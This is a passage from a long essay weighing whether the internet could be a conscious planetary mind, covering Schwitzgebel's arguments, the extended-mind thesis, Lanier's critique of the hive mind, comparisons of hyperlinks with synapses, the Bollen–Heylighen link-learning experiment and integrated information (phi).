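The philosopher David Chalmers suggested another doubt to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. The United States may owe its abilities mostly to those of individual Americans and only slightly to the relations between them. The same might be true of the gardening forum, whose readers had worked out nearly everything that mattered in their own heads. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's visual system may likewise do most of the processing needed to spot a snake before it passes the result to the rest of the animal. This reply is fair, because many theories of the human mind also assign the difficult processing to subsystems. But the forum still resembles a mammoth steered by two little people who talk to each other, which Schwitzgebel concedes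 might lack experience of its own.

### Can conscious beings have conscious parts?

A quicker way to exclude nations is an anti-nesting principle, a rule that no conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam included one in his early functionalism so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain, and integrated information theory has its own version. Such a rule would exclude any planetary mind that had people as parts. It would not exclude a mind made only of machines, unless some of those machines were themselves conscious.

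Block rejects Putnam's rule, although it would rule out his own counterexample. He imagines creatures smaller than electrons who build ships and fly them to imitate the particles of ordinary matter. A traveller who ate and breathed such matter for a few years would come to be made mostly of these ships and their crews. Her brain would work as before, and Block does not believe she would stop feeling pain. He suggests that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole.

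The French philosopher François Kammerer turned a similar idea into a more careful principle in a 2015 reply to Schwitzgebel. *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), Schwitzgebel's response, quotes it in full. In brief, a whole that seems to be conscious is not conscious if two conditions hold:

- At least one of its parts has a role that it can perform only by having conscious thoughts about the whole.
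- Without any part in such a role, the whole would lose the organisation that made it seem conscious.

A diplomat has to think about the United States to represent it, and if nobody thought about the country, it would stop behaving like one. On this principle, then, the United States has no experience of its own. The antheads still have experiences, because no insect thinks about the mammoth, and so does Block's traveller, provided that the crews can do their work without thinking about her. The principle also fits the ordinary judgement that when a car and its driver together avoid obstacles and find their way home, only the driver is conscious.

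Schwitzgebel calls this the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has met, but raises three objections. One is that the principle may not rule out consciousness in every group. He mainly wants to know whether any group of people is conscious, and some groups might work without their members thinking about them. Even Americans may be thinking of a government or a territory rather than the scattered collection of people and artefacts he has in mind.

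Another concerns the word "only" in the first condition. Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages its video feeds from part of the Tonga Trench. On Monday he has never heard of the group. On Tuesday he learns of it and carries on as usual. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he does not want the group to go blind there. On Thursday he feels better. The feeds never change, yet if Leo needed his thought about the group to keep working on Wednesday, the condition implies that the group lost its experience of the trench that day and regained it on Thursday. Kammerer could reply that the job itself never required the thought, even if Leo needed it to keep going. Schwitzgebel answers that if the condition is read that strictly, hardly any job would require conscious thought, since Kammerer allows that unconscious systems can perform very complex roles.

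The third objection is that the principle lacks independent support. Kammerer defends it on grounds of simplicity, arguing that if the members' thoughts already explain what the group does, we don't need to add a group mind. But we could also explain a person's behaviour cell by cell, and we don't conclude that the person has no mind. Explaining a group's behaviour through its members also isn't always simpler. An army may land at one beach because that beach offers the clearest route to the capital, and giving the motives of every general and private would take far longer.

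I find the Leo case less damaging than the third objection, since anyone who thinks experience depends on more than a system's overall organisation must accept some odd cases like it. The appeal to simplicity was supposed to be our reason to believe the principle, but it doesn't single out groups.

Kammerer's principle excludes the United States but may not exclude the internet. The gardener with the yellowing tomatoes and the people who answered her did not need to think about the internet as a whole, and most users contribute without doing so. Some of the engineers who run the network must think about large parts of it, but perhaps none has to think about a mind made of the network and its users. This would remove an objection to the view, but it would not be evidence that the network feels anything.

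### What each side has to give up

Materialists who want to deny that nations have experiences need a reason that does not also rule out creatures they believe are conscious. Schwitzgebel considers three options besides the anti-nesting principle. They could say that nobody is conscious, which he thinks is at least as bizarre as a conscious country. They could require language, but this would exclude dogs and human infants, while the United States might still qualify because it issues statements. Or they could require neurons or something very like them, as Block and Searle are inclined to do. This is compatible with materialism but gives up the functionalist claim that organisation is enough for consciousness. They must also either say which feature of neurons matters or deny that Schwitzgebel's hypothetical supersquids and antheads have experiences, even though these creatures describe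 their feelings.

A materialist who takes none of these ways out has to give up the common-sense belief that groups of people feel nothing beyond what their members feel. When Schwitzgebel announced the paper in *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left open whether readers should accept this conclusion, abandon materialism, look for a principled way between the two, or distrust this whole style of philosophy. The last option has some appeal because the argument depends on our judgements about animals that nobody has encountered, but the same distrust applies to the confident denial that a nation could feel anything.

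Koch has given up the premise that sheer size brings the internet near to consciousness, which made his 2012 claim so striking. Anyone who wants to keep the claim needs another premise, and Schwitzgebel's argument is not enough on its own. A person could accept that his squids, antheads and nation are conscious and still deny that the internet feels anything, because it does not yet act as a single entity. To include the internet now, a defender would have to drop the requirement of coordinated behaviour and accept a great deal of complex interaction as enough, which would revive Pigliucci's objection about ecosystems.

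## The view that the internet is a medium and not a mind

Sceptics can accept much of what Heylighen and Schwitzgebel say and still hold that the internet only carries and stores the thoughts of the people who use it. They have to explain why such a large network would not become a mind, and why it so often looks like one.

### Dennett on design, Carroll on selection

Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance Heylighen and Beigi borrow, conceded a good deal when Slate asked him about Koch's claim that the internet might already feel something. He agreed that the internet has the right material and the right sort of connectivity to be the physical basis of a planetary mind. But he thought it "unlikely in the extreme" that it would be conscious. His argument runs roughly as follows:

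1. A network is conscious only if it has enough of the right architecture, meaning the way its parts connect and what those connections do.
2. Evolution organised the connections in brains to serve specific purposes. Even human and chimpanzee brains, which are alike in many ways, differ in their architecture.
3. The processes that produced the internet served entirely different purposes.
4. A network designed for other purposes is very unlikely to share enough of the brain's architecture by accident.

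The claim about purposes is easy to defend. Companies lay cables where they expect paying traffic, and routers forward data packets by address, regardless of their content. The claim about accident is harder to assess, because Dennett does not say which features a mind needs. If a mix of local and long-distance links were enough, a network could acquire that mix simply because it is cheap to build. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't help him much either, because few people doubt that chimpanzees have experiences, so the features that set our brains apart from theirs can't be necessary for having experiences.

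The physicist Sean Carroll accepted that the internet could have the computational capacity of a conscious brain, but said that capacity alone does not make anything conscious. Real brains reached their present form through millions of generations of natural selection, and he saw nothing similar pushing the internet towards consciousness. His argument bears more directly than Dennett's on whether the internet could become a mind, because it concerns how the network could acquire the right architecture. Dennett's concerns what the network is like, and would be refuted if the network were found to have that architecture.

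In an essay for Edge, the computer scientist David Gelernter says that intelligence evolved because genetic mutation supplied endless slight variations and survival or death tested them. He says that neither condition holds on the internet, and compares waiting for intelligence to emerge there to flooring the accelerator of a car that has no motor. He also argues that "intelligence" can only mean human-like intelligence, so a new kind would be as absurd as a new flavour of chocolate that didn't taste of chocolate. This second argument is less persuasive, because a defender of the planetary mind could give the new thing another name and ask whether the internet has it.

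Koch regards consciousness as a fundamental property of the universe, like mass or energy, which offers a possible answer to Carroll. If Koch is correct, a system with the right structure would be conscious however that structure arose, so selection would not have to favour consciousness itself. But something would still have to produce the structure, and Koch's view does not answer Carroll's question about what that could be.

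### Selection among the parts

Defenders can reply that selection is common on the internet. People repeat some ideas and forget others. Programmers copy code, alter it and keep the versions that work. Websites compete for visitors, and a protocol that enough machines use can replace its rivals. Gelernter is therefore wrong if he means that nothing online varies and competes.

Selection among parts of the internet favours whatever helps those parts spread. A headline spreads because people click on it, and a protocol spreads because it is easy to install and other machines already use it. Both can spread without making the network as a whole better at thinking.

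Selection among the parts of a system can still benefit the whole. When you catch an infection, your immune system multiplies the cells that best recognise it. But the rules of this selection evolved because animals with good immune systems left more offspring. Without such rules, competition inside a body can destroy it, as when cancer cells outgrow their neighbours. The internet's rules come from companies, governments and standards bodies, none of which is trying to give the network a mind.

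Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, ask whether humanity could evolve global legal and technical systems to manage the environment. They argue that the complex traits that keep a living system stable come from long evolution in a population of systems, not from self-organisation alone. They estimate that humanity lacks the population structure to evolve such traits at the global scale. Their subject is the environment, not minds, but the internet lacks such a population even more clearly, because there is only one internet. The novelist Robert Sawyer told Slate that having no rivals or companions would have an enormous impact on the psychology of a conscious internet. Their absence also makes it harder to see how the internet would have acquired a psychology at all.

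The internet outlasted rivals such as France's Minitel, but that was a single contest among a few networks, and the winner left no varied offspring to compete in another. Brains needed a very long series of contests to evolve, in which each generation could improve on the last.

A system without offspring might still undergo a weaker sort of selection, in which unstable arrangements break down and stable ones remain. Some newer versions of the Gaia theory rely on this. Waring and colleagues object that global reorganisation would be very slow and would have to outweigh much faster selection among smaller groups. Slowness is less of a problem for the internet, which can reroute data in seconds, but companies and states keep changing the network to suit themselves. Even if selection for persistence were stronger, it would favour features that keep the network working, such as spare cables,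 rather than thought.

The American philosopher Susan Schneider believes that a global brain is coming or may already be here, but she agrees that Darwinian evolution will not produce it. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she says its development depends on market forces, regulation, and the speed and cost of computing. She describes how companies profit from joining their services. Alphabet, which owns Google, connects search, email, maps and translation so that they share data and respond to one another. Deliberate integration is the best answer to Carroll, because engineers can build things that natural selection never would.

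The example of Alphabet also shifts the subject from the whole internet to one company's services. Alphabet can shape those services as a group because it owns them, and competition gives it a reason to improve them. Nobody owns the whole internet, and it has no competitors. Schneider does not claim that the entire internet will become one intelligence, and she allows for several global brains. Carroll's argument is therefore strong against the idea that the internet will become a mind on its own, but weak against the idea that somebody will build an intelligent system that uses it.

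### Minds that extend into the web

Even if the internet isn't a mind, people can do much more with it than without it. One explanation is that the web extends individual minds.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a person's thinking can include things outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time needed to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. If a chip in a player's brain did the turning, we would count it as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers say we should treat the button the same way, because it differs only in being outside the skull.

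Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They count the notebook as part of his mind because it is reliably there when he needs it and guides what he does, but they don't claim that his experiences extend into it.

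Suppose a bicycle mechanic can never remember which way to unscrew a left pedal. Each time, she types the same words into a search engine, opens the same page, reads that the left pedal loosens clockwise, and turns her spanner that way. On the extended-mind view, the search engine and the page serve as her memory, and the belief about pedals is hers.

If the network were a mind, we might expect the information to guide its behaviour, but it only guides the mechanic and the other people who read the page. Suppose another website says that left pedals loosen anticlockwise, and a second mechanic relies on it. One of the mechanics will soon find that the pedal won't move and will have to change their mind. The network can store both answers indefinitely because it never has to use either of them to remove a pedal.

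Unlike Otto's notes, the mechanic's clicks may help the next person who searches, so they fit Heylighen's account of traces in a shared medium better than they fit the extended mind. But the animals in Heylighen's account also make the path easier for those that follow, and we don't conclude from this that the field has a mind.

Philosophers disagree about whether the web can be part of even one person's mind. Joseph Fulda, in *"The Extended Mind"—Extended*, recalls that when he lost internet access for four days, he felt as if part of his mind had gone. His experience is suggestive, but a commuter may feel equally lost when the trains stop running. Schneider describes how critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that information from a laptop reaches the brain through the senses and isn't integrated closely enough with the brain's own processing. A healthy person can also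 still think normally without the laptop. Schneider suspects that a laptop does not extend the mind but that a brain implant could. Her example is an artificial hippocampus, which would replace a brain region that we need to form new memories.

The web as a whole is a weaker candidate for part of a person's mind than the mechanic's favourite page. Otto had already learned the information he wrote in his notebook, but much of what a search turns up is new to the person searching. She is learning it, as she might from a stranger, rather than remembering it.

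Neither view implies that the network has a mind of its own. On the critics' view, the web is a very useful tool. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the same page may be part of many people's minds, but sharing it doesn't merge those minds, just as a couple who share a calendar still have separate minds.

A defender of the planetary mind can still use part of the argument. If a mind can extend beyond the skull, a single mind might include many people and machines. Clark and Chalmers mention research on the cognitive properties of groups. But Otto was already a person with plans when he picked up the notebook, and we count it as part of his mind because of how he uses it. A defender would have to show that the planetary system also has plans that its parts serve. Schneider keeps the two theories separate, and thinks a person could be part of a global brain, exchanging information with it in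 both directions, without having an extended mind.

### Lanier and the people behind the hive mind

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, helped popularize the idea of an online "hive mind". A passage in *Over the long term, the future is decided by optimists*, on his website, compares people to bees in a hive and calls us "mere neurons in the network". In *Digital Maoism*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2006) objects to this way of talking. He argues that the internet's value lies in the people it connects, and that we devalue them if we start to believe that the internet itself has something to say. He says he isn't arguing about whether such entities exist.

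Lanier's main example is popurls, a website Kelly had recommended as the best way to watch the hive mind. It collected headlines from sites that had collected them from elsewhere. When Lanier looked at it in May 2006, he found a story about a student's ice cream-eating record but nothing about an experimental diabetes treatment that might prevent nerve damage. The site mentioned a serious earthquake in Java a few times, but readers had to go through several layers of sites to find the journalists who had reported it. Lanier also worried that Google News had a more secure financial future than many of the reporters whose work it displayed.

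Lanier's objection is largely moral, and a belief can have bad effects and still be true. But it also raises a problem about evidence. If we credit the hive mind with an encyclopedia article and then use the article to show that the hive mind is intelligent, we have counted the writers' intelligence as the network's. Lanier adds that people lower their standards to make a supposed new intelligence look clever, as they did with Microsoft's animated paper clip assistant.

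He accepts that a group can be smarter than a person if particular people choose its questions, if a simple result such as a number shows how good its answer is, and if individuals do much of the quality control.

Several of the replies published by Edge defended Wikipedia by denying that it was a hive mind. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that its authors are individuals who use their own judgement. The writer Clay Shirky, in a reply quoted by the Institute for the Future of the Book, called the hive mind a catchphrase used by people who don't understand how such projects work, and described Wikipedia as a community with many ways of regulating its edits. These replies answer Lanier's criticism of Wikipedia well, but they don't support the idea of a planetary mind, because Wales and Shirky agree with Lanier that people do the thinking. Rushkoff (2006), in *Response to Jaron Lanier's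 Digital Maoism*, thought the disagreement was smaller than it looked, because Lanier wanted individuals to keep collective activity in check, not abolish it.

Kelly kept the term "hive mind", replying that the hive mind keeps taking us further than seems possible, although he conceded that it needs some design and control from above to take us where we want to go. In *The World Question Center 2008*, Kelly (2008) says that Wikipedia changed his mind, and that other things that are impossible in theory may also work in practice. Wikipedia's success is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about what groups can't do, but it is not evidence of a planetary mind, which nobody has found.

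The historian George Dyson answered more boldly that we would be unable to fathom a real artificial intelligence, so it might look as pointless as the repeated edits to Lanier's Wikipedia entry that described him as a film director because of one short film. If so, the news that popurls selects can't show whether there is a mind behind it. This reply protects the idea from criticism, but if a mind could look like anything at all, no behaviour could be evidence for one either.

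Lanier returned to the subject in 2009 with the essay "Confusions of the Hive Mind". The novelist David Brin partly agreed with him in Communications of the ACM, complaining that online platforms encouraged groupthink. But Brin blamed immature tools and hoped better ones would help strangers form teams, divide up work and solve problems quickly.

Shirky later argued that groups can have ideas that individuals can't, and he gave an example in which the group does seem to deserve the credit. He said that Mick Jagger with session musicians, however skilled, would not have been the Rolling Stones. Carr (2010), in *Nick Carr responds to Clay Shirky*, was not persuaded that this was a counterexample. Shirky is probably right about the band, but its members knew one another and could hear what the others were playing, which is not true of most people online. Lanier could also accept the example,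 because people can praise the band without forgetting who its members were.

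## Whether links work like synapses

Kelly's picture of people as neurons is part of a broader comparison that writers on the global brain have used since the 1990s. In it, a page or a user stands for a neuron, a link for a synapse, a message for a nerve impulse, and a new link for something learned. The comparison supports the idea of a brain-like network only where the paired parts do similar jobs. A diagram of dots joined by lines can represent either system, so looking alike in a diagram doesn't show that they work alike.

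### Pages and users as neurons

A neuron combines the signals it receives. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* (2024) explains that a neuron also changes how it responds as the pattern of input changes.

A web page resembles a neuron only in a diagram, where lines run into and out of both. The page receives nothing from the sites that link to it. If a thousand sites linked to a page of train times and then all removed their links, its text would stay the same. Some pages do combine many sources, such as a weather map that a program assembles from hundreds of stations, but hyperlinks play no part in combining them.

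Mayer-Kress and Barczys compare a person at a workstation to a neuron, which is a better match. Like a neuron, a person takes in messages from many sources and sends out something that depends on all of them. But this ability comes from people's own brains, and they had it before they had computers, so the likeness tells us little about the network.

### Hyperlinks as synapses

When a pulse reaches the end of an axon, the synapse acts on the next cell automatically. Some synapses act more strongly than others, and the difference is partly visible under a microscope because a synapse's size correlates closely with its strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used this correlation to study learning in the rat hippocampus in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. Activity can also strengthen or weaken a synapse. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network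 topology interact with plasticity* (2025) describes one hypothesis, in which a large, brief rise in calcium strengthens the synapse and a moderate, longer rise weakens it.

A plain hyperlink is an address written into a page. Bollen and Heylighen's *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* calls hyperlinks "directional and Boolean", meaning that a link points one way and is either present or absent. It has no strength, and clicking it does not change it. A link also sends nothing by itself, since opening a page does not open the pages it links to. It cannot inhibit either, because it works the same way whether the sentence around it recommends or condemns the linked page. A hyperlink resembles a synapse only in that it connects two units in one direction.

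Links look more like the associations between ideas in a person's memory, which is how Heylighen and Bollen use the comparison. An author links a page about tides to a page about the moon because the subjects belong together. But the link records an association the author had already made.

The comparison between new links and learning has the same problem. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, describe learning as a loop in which knowledge guides behaviour, the behaviour has an effect, and perceiving the effect corrects the knowledge. The web has no such loop. They write that the web as a whole "evolves, but does not adapt." If a hundred readers follow a link to bad medical advice and regret it, the link stays as it was until somebody edits the page.

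### Messages as nerve impulses

Routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, forward each packet by its address without changing its contents or merging it with other packets. A nerve impulse has no address and goes wherever the wiring leads. The receiving neuron adds its effect to those of other incoming impulses, so they do not survive as separate messages.

The internet resembles the brain more closely if we compare whole routes rather than single links. The neuroscientist Sejnowski (2006) makes this case in *When will the Internet become aware of itself?* Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex have about a one in a hundred chance of being directly connected, and neurons further apart have about a one in a million chance. Signals between distant regions therefore need efficient shared routes, and Sejnowski compares the brain areas that relay these signals to the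 hubs that relay packets on the internet. He adds that the internet chooses its routes according to traffic, and that its traffic rises and falls with the sun, as our own activity does.

Hubs in both the brain and the internet remove the need to connect every point directly to every other, but airlines use hubs for the same reason. The daily rhythm is a weaker parallel. Animals have internal clocks that keep running in constant darkness, whereas internet traffic falls at night mainly because people go to bed.

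Sejnowski also estimates that the cortex's neurons could together carry about a terabit (10^12 bits) per second, roughly the capacity of the internet's main lines at the time. He puts the cortex's storage at about 10^15 bits, with around a byte in each of its 10^14 synapses. He expected the internet to pass the brain on both measures by 2015. Like Koch's transistor count, these figures measure how much a system could carry or store, not what it does with the information.

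He is more cautious about the messages themselves. Distant parts of the cortex seem to coordinate through bursts of synchronised activity that last a few hundred milliseconds, and he suggests that these bursts might be a kind of packet, though with "quite different protocols". *Nine insights from internet engineering that help us understand brain network communication* (Graham, 2023) extends the comparison to how the brain routes signals. The brain can redirect signals by growing new connections, but this is far too slow to work within milliseconds or even minutes. On those timescales it must route signals over a fixed network, as the internet does with packets. Graham lists ways neurons might do this, such as gates at axon branches, but calls the evidence suggestive and says concrete models have yet to be developed.

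If Graham is right, the brain functions like the internet's routers and cables in that they share some methods of delivery. He deliberately leaves the web aside because how it organises information has nothing to do with routing. He also counts the postal system as a routing system, so a brain-like method of delivery would not by itself amount to brain-like thought.

In *Conferences with Internet Web-Casting as Binding Events in a Global Brain*, Das, Mayer-Kress and colleagues plotted how often people accessed recordings of an artificial life conference each week. Interest rose, then fell to a low level within about two weeks. They compared this curve with one showing how a group of neurons in the part of the brain that handles smell fired after a stimulus, and took the resemblance as support for the global brain. The comparison is misleading because the neurons were exciting one another,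 while nothing in the access figures shows that one listener prompted the next.

### The "Internet brain"

Some writers have extended the comparison to the whole nervous system. Liu (2017), in *City Brain, a New Architecture of Smart City*, describes the "Internet brain", a model he and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences first proposed in 2008. In this model, cloud computing is the central nervous system, networked sensors are the senses, and automated factories and vehicles are the motor system. *Research on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Liu and Shi, 2018) adds hearing, touch and memory, and connects the Internet brain to rivers and mountains. Liu also predicts that experiments will find a search engine like Google and an address system like the internet's IPv4 inside the human brain.

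One of Liu's comparisons does describe a shared function. In a reflex, a signal travels from a sense organ to a nerve centre and back out to a muscle. In his "cloud reflex arc", the signal follows the same path when a sensor detects a fire and alerts a server, which sends a robot to put the fire out. An ordinary fire alarm wired to a sprinkler also works this way.

The other labels are hard to test because they imply nothing about how the network behaves. If we called cloud computing the spinal cord, every server would work as it does now, and no measurement could show that the name was wrong. Liu's proposed "City IQ" doesn't test the labels either. It rates a city's network on useful qualities such as reliability, coverage and speed of response, but a city could score well whether or not its network worked like a brain.

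### A rule for strengthening links

Bollen and Heylighen saw what the hyperlink lacked and tried to supply it. In the system they built in the mid-1990s, every possible link from a page A to a page B has a strength, S(A, B). The links on each page appear in order of strength, with only the ten strongest visible at first. Each time a visitor follows a link, three rules change the strengths:

- Frequency: if the visitor goes from A to B, S(A, B) rises by 1.
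- Transitivity: if the visitor goes from A to B and then to C, S(A, C) rises by 0.5.
- Symmetry: if the visitor goes from A to B, S(B, A) rises by 0.3.

The frequency rule is a version of Hebb's rule that strengthens links between pages visited in succession rather than connections between cells active together. The other rules add candidate links that nobody has yet chosen. Some of these will be bad, such as a link from cat to cheese added because a visitor went from cat to milk to cheese. Candidate links therefore get smaller bonuses and rise further only if people use them. Bollen and Heylighen admit that the exact values are largely arbitrary.

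Suppose that the pages are single words and that all strengths start as random numbers below 0.1. The first visitor begins at "mind", chooses "knowledge", and then chooses "research". With invented starting values, the strengths change like this:

| Link | Before | Bonus | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mind → knowledge | 0.096 | 1 | 1.096 |
| knowledge → mind | 0.020 | 0.3 | 0.320 |
| knowledge → research | 0.098 | 1 | 1.098 |
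| research → knowledge | 0.050 | 0.3 | 0.350 |
| mind → research | 0.030 | 0.5 | 0.530 |

Every other link from "mind" is still below 0.1, so "research" moves from far down the list to second place, although nobody has clicked on it there. Each later visitor who chooses it adds another 1, but if visitors ignore it, other links will soon overtake it.

### The experiment with 150 nouns

Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, they ran the experiment twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time. They used the symmetry rule only in the second run. Volunteers from newsgroups and mailing lists started at a random word, chose the listed word that they thought went best with it, and then did the same from the word they had chosen. Bollen and Heylighen estimated that about 600 people took part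 in each run and made about ten choices each.

At the start, the list under "mind" began with "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 600 choices across the whole network, it began with "thought", "idea" and "research", though some earlier words, such as "law" and "light", remained. After 4,200 choices, the top five were "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view" and "education". The words had also formed groups that nobody had specified. One contained "age", "century", "evening" and "week", and another "authority", "control", "influence" and "power". The transitivity and symmetry rules had given bonuses to at least six of the second run's 20 strongest links before visitors began to choose those links regularly.

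Learning was uneven. A third of the grouped words fell into one large cluster about thinking and knowledge, and visitors who entered it tended to stay there. Words outside it got fewer visits, so their links developed less. The symmetry rule helped, because a strong link into the cluster now produced a weaker one leading out. Visitors also tended to pick words near the top of the list, which kept those words there, and only about one visitor in four asked to see more than the first ten.

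With so much feedback, accidents at the start could have decided the outcome, but limited evidence suggests that they didn't. The groups in the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent, which Bollen and Heylighen say is not conclusive. The link strengths had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In a later test, a simulated visitor with a fixed set of associations trained 20 networks from scratch. Their link strengths correlated at 0.79 with one another on average, and at 0.82 with the visitor's associations. The test shows that the rules can recover a pattern from somebody's choices. But because Bollen and Heylighen took the visitor's associations from the volunteers' networks, it is not independent evidence that those networks matched what the volunteers had in mind.

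### What the noun network still lacked

The links now had strengths that grew with use, but no rule ever lowered them. A neglected link could move down the list only when others overtook it. If 100 people had chosen a link and then everyone lost interest, a new rival starting from nothing would need more than 100 choices to pass it. Each bonus also mattered less as the totals grew, which is partly why the network changed so little after the early stages. Synapses do not seem to accumulate strength this way. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, discuss evidence that a synapse has only a limited number of strengths, in which case new memories automatically overwrite old ones.

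The links still passed nothing on by themselves, because a person had to choose every step. Heylighen and Bollen proposed to fix this with spreading activation. A search program would give a starting value to the pages that matched a query. Each page would pass some of its value along its links, more along strong ones than weak ones, and pages that received value through several links would add it up. In their example, a dog owner wants to know why the dog keeps licking a mirror. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" may find nothing, but activation could spread to "animal", "touching" and "glass" and reach a page about animals that like to touch glass surfaces. This would be much closer to what neurons do, although it would begin only when somebody entered a query.

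The whole noun network also ran as one program on one server. Bollen and Heylighen explained that on the real web, servers would have to share data on which pages a reader had come from, and links would have to be stored separately from the text so that they could change. They hoped new versions of the web's protocols would allow this. The web did not develop that way, and plain hyperlinks still have no connection strengths.

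### Where strengths change with use today

Companies that keep central records of what people click did not need new protocols. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described Google's records in its remedies decision in the government's monopoly case against the company. One Google system, Navboost, is in effect a giant table of what people searched for and which results they clicked. Google also records whether and how quickly a user returns from a page. Bollen and Heylighen proposed almost the same check in 1996, giving no bonus to a link if the reader went straight back. Unlike the noun network, Navboost stops counting clicks after 13 months.

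Another Google model, RankEmbed, learns from search logs and human ratings of search results. It can find a suitable page even when the page and the query use different words, which spreading activation was also meant to do.

Some of Google's stored connections do not depend on use in this way. Its Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, contains 500 billion connections. Google builds it from many data feeds with the help of thousands of employees and contractors, and the court found that it does not derive directly from users' searches and clicks.

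Recommendation systems are more like the noun experiment. Bollen went on to work with a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to the Principia Cybernetica Web, and the laboratory developed a system to recommend documents in its research library. In a simple recommendation system, connections can weaken as well as strengthen. A video site might find that 400 of the 1,000 people who watched a lesson on baking bread went on to one about sourdough, and give that connection a strength of 0.4. If only 100 of the next 1,000 do so, the strength falls to 0.25 over all 2,000 viewers.

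Language models have the most synapse-like parts, artificial neurons joined by connections with adjustable strengths called weights. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. This is the error-correcting loop that Bollen and Heylighen could not find in the web. The finished model also passes signals between artificial neurons without a person choosing each step.

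But these models learn mainly from what people have written, not from the paths people take between pages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google does not use search and click data in the main training of its Gemini models. The company had decided that the benefit was not worth the cost. Using a model doesn't normally change its weights either, unless its developer later trains on the conversations.

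### Whose learning is it?

All these systems learn from people on the web, but none stores what it learns in the web's links. If Google deleted Navboost, every hyperlink would remain unchanged, and Google's results would get worse while its rivals' results stayed the same. A language model's weights are stored in files that a company can move to another data centre.

A defender of the global brain can point out that this learning does affect the web. As with the gardening thread, a high ranking brings a page more readers and links, which affect how the search engine ranks it next. This feedback loop makes the web, its users and the search engine together more brain-like than the web of 1996 was, but that doesn't mean the loop produces thought. Even in the brain, the effect of a change in synaptic strength depends on where it happens. *Long-term potentiation* (2024), a review of research on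 lasting increases in synaptic strength, says that it helps to tell similar patterns apart in one part of the hippocampus and to learn sequences in another. In a search engine, the learned strengths help to rank results.

Brains also rely on particular regions for particular kinds of learning, so the defender might compare Google to a hippocampus. But a hippocampus serves the rest of one brain, whereas rival search engines keep separate records of how people use the same web. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to receive as much data as Google does in 13 months, and it could not learn from Google's data. The court ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of the data behind Navboost and RankEmbed, because Google had gained its advantage partly through unlawful agreements. It did not require Google to share the models it had built from the data, so each competitor will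 have to train its own.

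## How far the network is one integrated system

Google and Bing learn separately from the same web, which is one reason to doubt that the network is a single system. A firmer answer requires measuring how much the parts of a network depend on one another. Neuroscientists developed such a measure for brains, and two researchers at MIT have applied it to internet traffic.

### Measuring the whole against its parts

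The measure is phi (Φ). It is the information that a whole system's past gives about its present, minus the information that each part's past gives about that part's own present. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a system with two parts, A and B:

Φ = I(whole) − I(A) − I(B)

Here I(whole) is how much information the state of the whole one step ago gives about its state now, and I(A) and I(B) are the same measure for each part alone.

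Suppose two nodes, A and B, can each be on or off, and all four combinations are equally likely at the start. At every step, each node copies the other. If we know both past states, we know both present states, which is 2 bits of information. But knowing only A's past state doesn't help us predict A's present state, because A now has whatever state B had before. The same is true of B. So Φ = 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits.

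Now suppose that each node copies itself. The pair's past still gives 2 bits about its present, but each node's past now gives 1 bit about its own present, so Φ = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. We could predict the pair just as well by studying each node separately.

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, use a digital camera to show that a system can have many possible states without being integrated. A sensor with a million light detectors, each on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states. But no detector affects any other, so the camera would work just as well if somebody cut the chip into a million separate detectors. Its phi, the measure of integrated information, is therefore zero, however many detectors it has.

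With more than two nodes, the result depends on where we divide the system. Balduzzi and Tononi describe four nodes in two pairs, in which each node copies its partner and the pairs never interact. The current state of the whole system gives 4 bits of information about its past. If we divide the system between the pairs, each pair accounts for 2 of those bits and phi is zero, as it should be. If we cut through both pairs instead, we get 4 bits, which makes two separate systems look like one. Balduzzi and Tononi therefore search for the division across which the parts depend on each other least, after correcting for the sizes of the parts. This search quickly becomes impossible as the system grows, because there are about 6 × 10^29 ways to divide even 100 nodes into two groups.

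Calculating the earlier version of phi also requires finding causes by putting the system into every possible state and seeing what follows, which nobody can do to the internet. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, devised versions that need only a record of what a system did. One of them uses regression, a statistical method, to estimate the system's state at one moment from its state at another. It compares the errors of estimates based on the whole system with those of estimates based on its parts. As Barrett and Seth explain, these versions describe a system's actual behaviour, while the earlier one partly describes its capacity.

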